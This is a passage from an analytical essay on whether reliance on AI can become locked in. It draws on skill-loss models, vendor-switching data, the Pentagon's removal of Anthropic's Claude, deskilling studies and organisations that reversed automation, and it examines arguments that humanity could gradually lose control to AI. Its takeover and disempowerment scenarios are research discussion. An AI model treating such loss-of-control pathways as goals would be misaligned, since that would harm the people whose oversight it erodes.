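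Suppose 100 people choose one after another whether to work with AI, as in Arthur's model. AI gives 10 units of quality per unit of effort while up to 50 people use it, then steadily less as more join, reaching 5 for everyone when all 100 use it. Careful work without AI always gives 8. Each person also gains 0.2 for everyone who works the same way. The first person picks AI because 10 is more than 8, and the rest follow. By the end each person gets 25. Anyone who switched to careful work alone would get about 8, but if everyone switched, each would get 28.

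The example depends on nobody having an established way of working. If all 100 already worked carefully, the same gain from conformity would keep them from adopting AI. Hila gives no simulation or estimates to show which case is more realistic.

Hila also describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by delegating, no matter what the others do. A joint move to the better option is enough to escape lock-in because no one then wants to go back, but in a prisoner's dilemma everyone is still tempted to return to delegating, so the group needs lasting rules. Hila proposes group norms and institutional requirements such as audits and records of where information came from.

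### Customers who cannot easily leave a vendor

An organisation can depend on a particular AI company as well as on AI in general. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models how this dependence affects safety. In the model, a vendor decides how much to spend on preventing harm, and a customer decides how closely to monitor the system after adopting it. Monitoring produces evidence of problems, but the evidence is of little use if the customer cannot credibly threaten to leave or demand compensation. High switching costs weaken that threat, so the customer monitors less. The vendor is then less likely to face a penalty, so it spends less on prevention.

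In their example, the probability of harm is 60 per cent if the vendor does nothing. The vendor reduces it to 37 per cent when the switching cost is 9, and to 27 per cent when the cost is 1. Their equations give 21 per cent if switching is free, so lock-in accounts for only part of the risk. The vendor meets the same minimum standard of documentation in every case, and a buyer who looked only at the paperwork would see no difference.

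In this model, independent audits work better than easier switching because they do not rely on the customer to collect evidence. Strong enough audits eliminate the harm in the example, no matter how high the switching cost is. The figures are illustrative, and the model covers only one vendor and one period. A real vendor might also behave better to protect its reputation with future customers. The customer in this model loses influence over another company, which can happen even if the AI has no power of its own.

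### How much depends on short-sightedness

The lock-in in Lambiotte's model depends on people never planning ahead. Suppose someone with no skill left stops using AI while its benefit is 0.6. They earn less than 0.6 for about four and a half weeks, make up the loss after about eleven, and eventually gain almost 0.4 a week. This holds even if everyone else keeps using AI, because the payoff from working alone depends only on a person's own skill. Someone who can look three months ahead is therefore not locked in, unlike the owner of a typewriter or a railway that has to match everyone else's.

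An expert with foresight would also turn down the sixteen weeks of cheap AI, because using it would bring in an extra 3.2 over that time, but relearning the skill afterwards would cost about 4.8.

Foresight helps less when a skill takes years to acquire. If each unit of time is a year instead of a week, someone who gives up AI is better off only after about eleven years. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, giving it up is worthwhile only if the benefit of AI is below about 0.8. Between 0.8 and 1, it would make sense for experts to decline AI and for people who already depended on it to keep it. There is still hysteresis, but over a much narrower range than Lambiotte found.

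The person who decides whether to adopt AI may also look less far ahead than the person who loses the skill. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) found that a decision-maker may adopt AI even when they fully anticipate that it will erode a worker's skill. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that they also showed workers can end up worse off over their lifetimes than without AI if the decision-maker looks less far ahead than the worker, or if the firm ignores what the skill is worth to the worker. As with Arthur's first adopter, the people who choose are not the ones who will bear the harm. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), people who plan ahead make more effort than short-sighted people, but their effort still falls as AI assistance increases.

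### AI that works better for experts

Lambiotte's main model also assumes that AI-assisted work is equally good whoever does it. If AI works better for skilled people, users who lose their skill get less out of AI, which makes it less attractive to them. He tested this in a version with some crowding and random choice, where both outcomes were stable over a range of benefits 0.24 wide. The range narrowed to 0.14 when he added a fifth of the user's skill to the payoff from AI, and to 0.05 when he added two-fifths. Hysteresis can therefore survive a small benefit from expertise, but a large one nearly eliminates it.

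The models also hold AI's abilities fixed, although real systems are improving quickly. If b rises above 1 and stays there, people adopt AI because it beats expert work, and by the model's measure they are not trapped in a worse outcome. The difficulty of going back would matter if AI later became expensive or unreliable, or if people wanted to stop using it for reasons the payoffs leave out.

### Institutions that keep skills alive

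Lambiotte's model does not include any school, employer or professional body that requires people to practise. Frigerio and colleagues allow for AI users who keep a minimum level of skill, and find that a high enough minimum eliminates hysteresis. In the example where the stable range was 0.79 to 0.96, their approximate formula gives a sufficient minimum of just under half of an expert's skill.

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) simulated a rule that makes people do 20 per cent of their practice without AI. In the simulation, the rule preserved 92 per cent more capability than the baseline. Their model closely fits school test results from 15 countries, but that fit does not test the rule's effect.

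An employer has to give up some output today to keep workers in practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) treats this as an investment and finds that it becomes more demanding as AI improves. Workers get practice when AI fails, so when AI fails less often, the employer must involve them in more routine cases to maintain the same skill. The employer may also lose the benefit when a worker leaves, as an employer who retrains typists may.

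Reliance on AI may be harder to reverse than Lambiotte's model suggests, because his holdouts relearn at the same speed even if no experts are left to teach them. Park and colleagues assume that people need some capability to learn, and in their model capability collapses abruptly once AI passes a critical level. Frigerio and colleagues also acknowledge that relearning may become harder after long disuse.

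The basic asymmetry is more robust than any of the model's numbers. Lambiotte found that two stable outcomes persisted when people copied only those who earned more than they did, though the thresholds changed. The asymmetry depends on skills taking time to regain and on people judging by fairly short-term results. Lambiotte did not calibrate the model against data, so its thresholds and timings in weeks cannot be used as forecasts. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) built a model in which a stable level of human ability can disappear, but they still call irreversible decline caused by AI "a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question".

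## How reversible AI adoption has been in practice

Lock-in to AI could arise at any of several levels without the others. A hospital that uses AI to read scans may depend on a particular supplier, on the kind of chip that supplier's model runs on, and on a model design that much of the industry shares. Its doctors may also have come to rely on AI, whoever supplies it. They could rely on it as much as before even if the hospital changed supplier or the industry replaced its chips. Only this reliance on AI itself bears directly on gradual disempowerment, but most of the data concern suppliers, because companies change suppliers more often than they give up AI.

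### How often customers change models

The leading AI models are close in quality, so a customer loses little quality by switching from one company's models to another's. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, counts four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use only through a provider's service. Customers can also download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, where no supplier can withdraw them or raise the price.

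Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on tests with public ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen. Even on that estimate, a customer who switched entirely from closed to open-weight models would lose less than a year of progress.

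Few businesses had switched AI supplier by 2025. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns a stake in Anthropic, reported in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that 11 per cent of the businesses it surveyed had changed supplier in the previous year. Another 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23 per cent had changed nothing.

Market shares shifted considerably despite these figures, which on their own look like lock-in. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50 per cent in late 2023 to 25 per cent in mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose to 32 per cent. Shares could change this much with little switching because the market was growing so fast. Menlo estimated that business spending on access to models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months, so more than half of the later spending was new. VHS also overtook Betamax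 by winning new buyers in a growing market. New adopters did not follow the leader as they do in Arthur's model, so any increasing returns were too weak to lock the market in to OpenAI.

Many businesses use several AI suppliers at once, so they can move work between them gradually. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37 per cent used five or more models, up from 29 per cent a year earlier.

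The same survey found that switching was becoming harder as companies built agents, AI systems that carry out many steps by themselves. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, explain that an application built around one model's quirks can be costly to move to another. If an agent takes twenty steps, each with instructions suited to one model, a new model may fail at any of them. For individuals, the obstacle may be the record of past conversations. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that people become dependent on a company whose AI remembers their shared history far better than they do.

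People may stay with a model even when leaving is easy. OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models through a single connection, so switching can be as simple as changing the model's name in the code. Its *State of AI* report (2025) found that most users of a new model soon moved on, but that about 40 per cent of the people who took up Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 4 Sonnet around its launch were still using it five months later. These users probably stayed because the model worked well for them. Low rates of switching are therefore poor evidence of lock-in unless we also know how hard switching would have been.

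### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense faced a much harder switch in 2026. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused any such limits. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave the department six months to remove its products.

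The department depended heavily on Claude. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, through a partnership with the software company Palantir. Three rivals were available on unclassified ones. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, acknowledged that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" (Fortune, 2026). Its competitors had been slower to send engineers to work alongside the customer. CBS News obtained a memo showing that the systems affected included those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare.

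The Pentagon had a replacement model within hours of the blacklisting, when OpenAI announced a deal to supply the classified networks, according to Scientific American. Replacing what had been built around Claude was slower. Air Force Times (2026) reported that Maven, a Palantir system for analysing intelligence and selecting targets, used prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of the software. Other developers stood to lose agents they had made for searching large amounts of data. A replacement system also needed security certification, which the head of one contractor thought could take 12 to 18 months. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start the transition in military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud,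 Official Says* (2026).

Contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude. Software companies build on one another's products, so a customer can't always tell whether an application depends on Anthropic. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), the Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors in July to report every use of Claude by 1 August and remove Claude a month later. The bureaucracy was also slow. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order of less than a page. New memos moved the department's deadline from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September.

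Some of the delay was deliberate. Staff who preferred Claude stalled, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, hoping for a settlement before the deadline. No settlement came, and an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in late September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

According to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), a unit could apply for an exemption to keep Claude for "mission-critical activities" if it had no viable alternative and submitted a plan to limit the risk. Only the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could approve an exemption. Any exemptions she approved are unlikely to have covered much of the classified work. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*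 (2026) reports that Michael said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of it had already moved, and that Maven had moved months earlier.

BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The report came 220 days after Hegseth's announcement and 39 days after his original deadline, but well short of the 12 to 18 months forecast for certification alone.

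It is harder to tell what the military lost. Palantir's technology chief said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, but neither man was a neutral judge. In March a Pentagon official had told Air Force Times that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand in Excel, and a contractor complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. That official mainly blamed the Pentagon's platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email.

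The Pentagon could order its staff and contractors to switch, could afford the work and had several capable suppliers to choose from. The case is good evidence that such a customer can replace a deeply embedded supplier in about seven months. It is weaker evidence about a company that would have to justify the expense to its owners. Michael has since called it a mistake to depend on any single model, and the department now uses several.

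The Pentagon did not become less reliant on AI. One official told Vincent that team members had to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official.

### Chips and the transformer

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't the best idea. Her main example was neural networks, the basis of most AI today. Researchers had worked out many of the essential methods by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time ran them poorly. Neural networks became dominant only after 2012, when researchers ran them on graphics processors (GPUs) developed for video games. Hooker illustrated the difference GPUs made with two experiments. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats,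 and a year later another team used two such cores and four GPUs for the same task.

Hooker describes a case of technical interrelatedness, in which chipmakers design for the methods researchers already use and researchers favour methods that run well on existing chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, also owns CUDA, the software that many AI programmers use to control them. A developer who moves to another company's chips may have to rewrite and retune a lot of code.

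Large AI developers have shown that they can use chips other than Nvidia's. Google trains its Gemini models on chips of its own design, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. These companies can spread the cost of adapting their software over billions of dollars' worth of computing, which a small developer can't.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had less choice, because US export controls restricted which Nvidia chips it could buy. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on chips from China's Huawei. It went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips to run the finished model. By December 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, Huawei's Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. DeepSeek also published the code,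 which should make it easier for others to do the same. This is good evidence that developers can run models without Nvidia, but weaker evidence that they can train them without it, because training may require thousands of chips to work together for weeks and small faults can ruin the result.

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the basis of nearly all leading language models. Its central step, called attention, compares the words in a text with one another, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Researchers have developed alternatives in which the amount of computation grows only in proportion to length.

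In early 2025 the Chinese company MiniMax released models that used a form of attention that needs less computation in most of their layers, but its M2 model of October 2025 returned to full attention throughout. MiniMax explained that the alternative had done worse on complex reasoning and that its supporting software was much less mature. The first reason suggests that the transformer prevailed because it performed better. The second reflects the kind of advantage Hooker described, which a design gets from already being widely used.

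Other developers have moved partly away from the transformer. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) surveys ten recent open-weight designs, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, which replaces attention in three of every four layers with a substitute that needs less compute. A model can mix old and new layers, which makes it much easier to leave the transformer gradually, whereas a railway can't change the gauge of three-quarters of its track and keep running the same trains. As with nuclear reactors, no alternative has been developed enough for a fair comparison.

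### AI as a way out of old software

AI can also weaken lock-in to other technologies. Much of the work of replacing old software is rewriting the code that depends on it, and AI is good at this. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci et al., 2025) describes 39 migrations that three developers carried out over twelve months. AI generated about three-quarters of the 595 code changes, and the developers estimated that it halved the time they needed. Airbnb's engineers reported in 2025 that they had converted almost 3,500 test files to a new framework in six weeks with AI, a job they had expected to take a year and a half by hand.

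These cases were favourable because the engineers could run automatic checks that showed whether the new code worked. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, points out that AI still struggles with old systems whose connections nobody has documented and whose business rules exist only in employees' habits. These are often the systems that companies find hardest to replace.

Klotz also considers companies that use AI to write their own software instead of buying it. These companies no longer depend on a software vendor, but they come to depend on an AI supplier. He expects the new dependence to be weaker, because several suppliers offer similar models and the company can take its code with it. Software vendors can respond by adding AI features that make their own products harder to leave. Klotz offers no data on the net effect. The Pentagon's experience fits his view that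 customers can replace an AI supplier, although Maven shows that the software around the model is not always easy to move.

A company that replaces its old software in this way may still come to rely more on AI in general. If AI wrote the new code, another AI can probably maintain it, but the company's own programmers may never have learned how it works. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, expects new path dependencies as AI takes over software production, and thinks control over the knowledge and infrastructure behind that production will become more important.

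### Measured losses of skill

The best-known evidence that experienced professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to point out suspicious growths on the screen. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

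Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the loss is real, then for every 1,000 patients examined, the doctors missed adenomas in about 60 whom they would previously have diagnosed.

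The study was observational, so something other than the doctors' skill may have changed between the two periods. In the second period, the doctors also performed 734 examinations with AI, which raised their total from 795 to 1,382 and may have made them less thorough. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first period. Loss of skill alone would not obviously explain this, since the AI was there to help. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients might. The result is a serious warning, but it doesn't establish how much skill the doctors lost.

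Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about people who are still learning. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students practising mathematics in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam that everyone took unaided. A second version of the chatbot gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. Its users did far better in practice than students without AI and about as well in the exam, so the harm depended on how the AI helped.

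In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin studied 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use AI averaged 50 per cent on a quiz about the library afterwards, against 67 per cent for those who wrote the code by hand. The AI group finished only slightly faster, and the difference was not statistically significant.

These learners failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one they already had. But a profession can still lose its skills this way, because the experts retire and their successors never become as good.

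Older forms of automation suggest which skills are most at risk. Lambiotte cites evidence that habitual use of satellite navigation goes with a decline in spatial memory, even among expert drivers. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) reports tests of 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator. Most could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, but they had more trouble with the mental tasks automation usually handled, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Aviation has relied on automation for decades while trying to preserve pilots' ability to fly without it. Airlines were already testing pilots regularly in simulators when, in 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often.

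None of the three AI studies measured how quickly people recovered their skills after they stopped using AI. That speed is the most important missing number, because Lambiotte's threshold for a return depends on it. A doctor who regains her old detection rate in a month loses little by switching back, but one who needs three years may never find a good time to do it.

### Organisations that brought people back

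Some companies have reversed decisions to replace people with AI. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began recruiting staff so that customers could always speak to a person, though the assistant continued to handle most enquiries.

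In 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The employees' union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed its decision and admitted that it had misjudged how many staff it needed. It apologised and offered to let the affected employees stay.

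These reversals were easy because they came early. The bank's employees had only just left their jobs, Klarna could recruit from a large pool of people who knew how to deal with customers, and the Pentagon staff who went back to Excel still remembered how to use it. These cases fit Lambiotte's finding that going back depends on how many people still work well without AI, but they don't show what happens after ten years, when such people may be hard to find.

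Of the three kinds of dependence, reliance on a supplier has the clearest switching costs, and observations so far suggest that large customers can usually overcome them within months. Dependence on Nvidia's chips and the transformer has lasted longer, though some developers have partly moved away from them, and nobody has shown that the industry would be better off with something else. Reliance on AI itself matters most for loss of control, but there is the least evidence about whether it can be reversed. The skill losses could make reversal hard, but few organisations have tried to give AI up after depending on it for long. Most may keep using it simply because they find it useful.

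Economists have found a way to distinguish such a preference from lock-in. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn and colleagues asked American university students about TikTok. On average, students wanted $59 to give up their own account for four weeks while others kept theirs, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, do the same. The average student was therefore locked in to TikTok. Asking the same questions about AI could show whether students and programmers use it because they want to or because everyone around them does.

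## Whether lock-in can explain loss of control without autonomous technology

As with wall sockets, people can be locked in to AI without losing control of anything important. Getting from lock-in to loss of control takes a longer argument, whose parts appear in several works on AI risk:

1. Each person or organisation gains by handing work to AI, given what everyone else is doing.
2. Handing work over makes it more costly to take back.
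3. The combined result of these choices harms people.
4. The people it harms cannot organise a joint exit.
5. So people keep their formal authority but lose effective control.

The argument requires no claim about what AI systems want. Its conclusion could be true even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

### Who makes the argument

Kulveit and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument. They expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to companies that don't, and states to face similar pressure from rival states. They also describe how skills could disappear before AI has replaced anyone. A student who expects AI to translate legal documents in ten years has little reason to spend five years learning to do it, and employers have little reason to train her. The resulting shortage of translators makes AI more necessary. They call this anticipatory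 disinvestment.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the process more briefly and calls it "self-reinforcing dependence". Businesses first use AI for emails and administration, and later to run departments and supply chains. Once AI sets the pace of business, everyone needs more of it to keep up. The paper compares the result to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. It says people lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this path dependence, because each decision to rely on AI makes it slightly harder to act without it.

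Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give the most cautious version of the argument in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They treat gradual delegation as one possible route to a permanent loss of human influence, and insist that each step needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Kulveit and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Sienicki and Sienicki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adopter gains by delegating | Yes, because of competition | Yes, because of competition | Possible |
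| Taking work back becomes more costly | Yes, as people stop acquiring skills | Yes, as skills fade and infrastructure comes to need AI | Yes, unless people maintain alternatives |
| The result harms people | Argued at length | Mostly assumed | Needs separate evidence |
| No joint exit | Argued from people's loss of bargaining power | Argued from the cost of switching off and from military rivalry | Needs separate evidence |
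| Formal authority outlasts control | Yes | Implied | Possible |

### Danger without a culprit

In 2019, analysts usually sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division draws attention only to the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, the danger that arises from incentives and relations among many actors.

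One example is the railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables meant that European governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped to cause the First World War, although the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them.

Another example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected her early enough to prevent the crash by emergency braking, but engineers had turned that function off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors when Uber's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing the project. More careful engineers might have helped, but they would have been under the same pressure.

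Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the risk would fall much if one person or organisation behaved differently. Under lock-in it would not, because one company's refusal to delegate would barely change everyone else's incentives. But calling such a risk structural does not explain it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on an effective altruism forum, warns that a category defined by the importance of structural causes would have vague boundaries. Lock-in is a more specific claim, so evidence can count against it more easily.

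### Do adopters gain, and does it matter who went first?

Adopters do not always gain from delegating work to AI. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank both brought people back after delegating too much. The argument requires only that adopters gain often enough, and they will probably gain more often as AI improves. It is less clear that the gains depend on the order of events, as they do in Arthur's models.

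Suppose two law firms use AI to write contracts. If both pay people to check the contracts, each earns 3. If neither does, clients trust them less and each earns 1. If only one firm skips the checks, it earns 4 and its rival earns 0. Skipping the checks pays better whatever the other firm does, so both skip them and earn 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Hila uses to describe careless delegation. The firms are locked in, since a firm that restored the checks alone would fall from 1 to 0. But this outcome is not path-dependent, because the firms would have reached it from any starting point.

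Other rivalries do depend on history. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought America would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage in speed. If all the great powers think like this, they can all avoid these weapons, but once one adopts them the others will follow, so early events and assurances matter a great deal.

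Competition may be the best reason to expect widespread delegation. But where competition works as it does for the law firms, early choices hardly matter, so the historical evidence on path dependence is of little use in predicting the outcome.

### How costly is it to take work back?

Nobody has measured how quickly people regain skills they have lost by relying on AI. The most alarming estimate comes from the model by Park and colleagues, in which a society that delegates to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. They acknowledge that current evidence supports the model's rates of skill loss but not its critical thresholds. That estimate therefore deserves little confidence until someone tests those thresholds.

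Taking work back from AI requires more than skilled people. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can have the legal right and the technical means to switch off an AI system but no other way to keep an essential service running. After one system is switched off, others may also keep acting on its earlier output. Independent backup systems, retained experts and rehearsed procedures all make it easier to stop. Park and colleagues recommend regular "fire drills", in which people practise working without AI. How hard it is to take work back therefore depends partly on how much people spend on preparation, and an organisation under competitive pressure may be tempted to cut that spending first.

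### Why the result should be harmful

Lock-in by itself gives no reason to expect a bad result. Kulveit and colleagues therefore rely on their claim that institutions serve people largely because the institutions need them.

In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of output. Companies need people as workers and customers. If AI did most of the work and wages fell towards zero, companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Governments also need people, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded mainly by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them.

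Oil states provide only limited support, because their political history matters too. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in the North Sea, and it has remained one. Governments also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work but do vote. People have political influence partly because the economy needs them, but also because they have established rights, including the vote. We do not know how long these rights would last if hardly anyone's work were needed, since no country has been in that position.

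The harm may also be hard to recognise. In the milder of two scenarios that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people become richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. Whether that is bad depends on how much influence matters for its own sake. People's standards may change too. Hila borrows Winner's term "reverse adaptation" for adjusting one's ends to fit the available means. For example, a school that uses AI to mark essays might come to value the kind of essay that AI can mark well. If that happened widely, people might say they were satisfied, and observers would disagree about whether this was evidence of success or part of the harm.

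### Why one lock-in should spread to everything

Each technology in the historical cases dominated one activity, but losing control of a society would require much broader dominance. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of control spread because power in one domain can be used to gain power in another, as when tobacco companies used their profits to influence laws and public attitudes.

They also argue that a remedy in one domain can cause problems in another. Suppose a government taxes the profits of AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would depend on the state for their living. The state would no longer depend on their taxes, so it would find it easier to ignore them.

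These links can also work in people's favour. A government that still answers to its voters can restrain companies, and a public that distrusts AI can change what companies sell and what politicians promise. Kulveit and colleagues agree that influence between domains can help or harm people, but they expect harm to prevail because companies, states and individuals all have reasons to delegate to AI. Those reasons justify concern, but they do not show that the pressures to delegate are stronger than the restraints in every domain.

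### Would people pay to escape?

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that people will pay to escape a remediable lock-in. This is a problem for the claim that lock-in could cause people to lose control over AI, because the worse the harm becomes, the more people gain by ending it. The claim therefore looks weakest where the predicted harm is most serious. A slightly inefficient keyboard may survive for a century because hardly anyone cares, but people would care a great deal about losing their livelihoods and their say in government.

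Countries have sometimes acted together against this kind of danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. They say such agreements require a shared definition of the problem, agreed limits, a way to monitor compliance and the political means to punish violations. Even then, an agreement may not last. The United States left the missile treaty in 2002, after thirty years.

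A good reply to the remediability objection is that if AI replaces people's work, the harm itself may remove the power they would need to end it. A typist who dislikes QWERTY, by contrast, still has her wages, her vote and her trade union, because her power to seek a remedy never depended on the keyboard.

Suppose an AI-run system harms each of 1,000 households by the equivalent of £20,000 a year and earns its owners £12 million. While the households have salaries, they can each pay the owners £12,000 to shut the system down and still be £8,000 better off. If they lose their jobs and can spare only £5,000 each, they can offer only £5 million, and the owners will refuse. If an economist measured the harm by what the households could pay, their poverty would lower the estimate from £20 million to £5 million, and the economist would call the system efficient even though it did as much harm as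 before.

People can also force a remedy without money. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with automated security forces would not depend on workers or soldiers, and might detect a revolt before it began. If they are right, people could lose both peaceful and violent ways to force a remedy at the same time.

This reply shows that people may be unable to escape once they have lost their power, but it does not explain why they would fail to act before then. Suppose a joint exit costs 40 today and 5 more each year as skills disappear, while the people who want it can raise 100 today and 5 less each year. They can afford to leave only in the first six years. The argument for loss of control therefore depends on their missing this deadline, which the remediability objection assumes they will meet.

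People could miss the chance to act early for several ordinary reasons. The benefits of AI may be obvious in the early years, while the harm is still only predicted. Kulveit and colleagues note that restrictions on AI usually mean giving up something valuable, and that the more is given up, the stronger the incentive to get round them. A country that acts alone may fall behind its rivals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that people who rely on AI for important decisions may lose the ability to recognise bad advice, which could make them slower to notice the danger. But none of these reasons makes failure certain, and the people who would have to act first have much more power than Kulveit and colleagues expect people to have by the end.

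### Authority without control

Formal authority can last for centuries after real control has gone. British monarchs can legally refuse to approve a bill passed by Parliament, but none has since 1708. Kulveit and colleagues think elected politicians could end up in a similar position, still voting on laws but relying on AI to propose and draft them and to explain existing law.

People can rely on expert advice without losing control. For Sienicki and Sienicki, control depends on whether people can still change a system's goals, challenge its decisions and revise the arrangements under which it operates. People do not need to supervise its every action or understand its every part. By this standard, a minister who accepts an AI system's advice every day remains in control if she could reject the advice tomorrow and get the work done some other way.

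The monarch's power also passed to other people. If everyone depends on a few companies' AI, those companies' owners may gain the control that everyone else loses, as Melman's remark about captives would suggest. The five-step argument explains how most people could lose control, but it doesn't show that everybody would. The owners would have to be trapped as well, perhaps because any owner who slowed down to supervise AI would lose to one who didn't.

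Showing that a loss of control is permanent requires still more evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. If a country's citizens have had little influence for twenty years, someone who calls this permanent must explain why later attempts to regain it would fail too. None of the historical lock-ins supports a claim of permanence.

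### Resistance and branching futures

Jedlička's main objection to gradual scenarios is that they contain only feedback that makes matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues describe displaced workers losing influence, which makes it easier to displace more of them. But displaced workers have also fought back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

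He expects society to divide. People who work for AI companies or depend on them may defend further automation, while those who lose jobs or independence may form a movement against it. Either side could win, and the outcome could differ between countries. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and the Chinese state tightly controls both companies and public debate.

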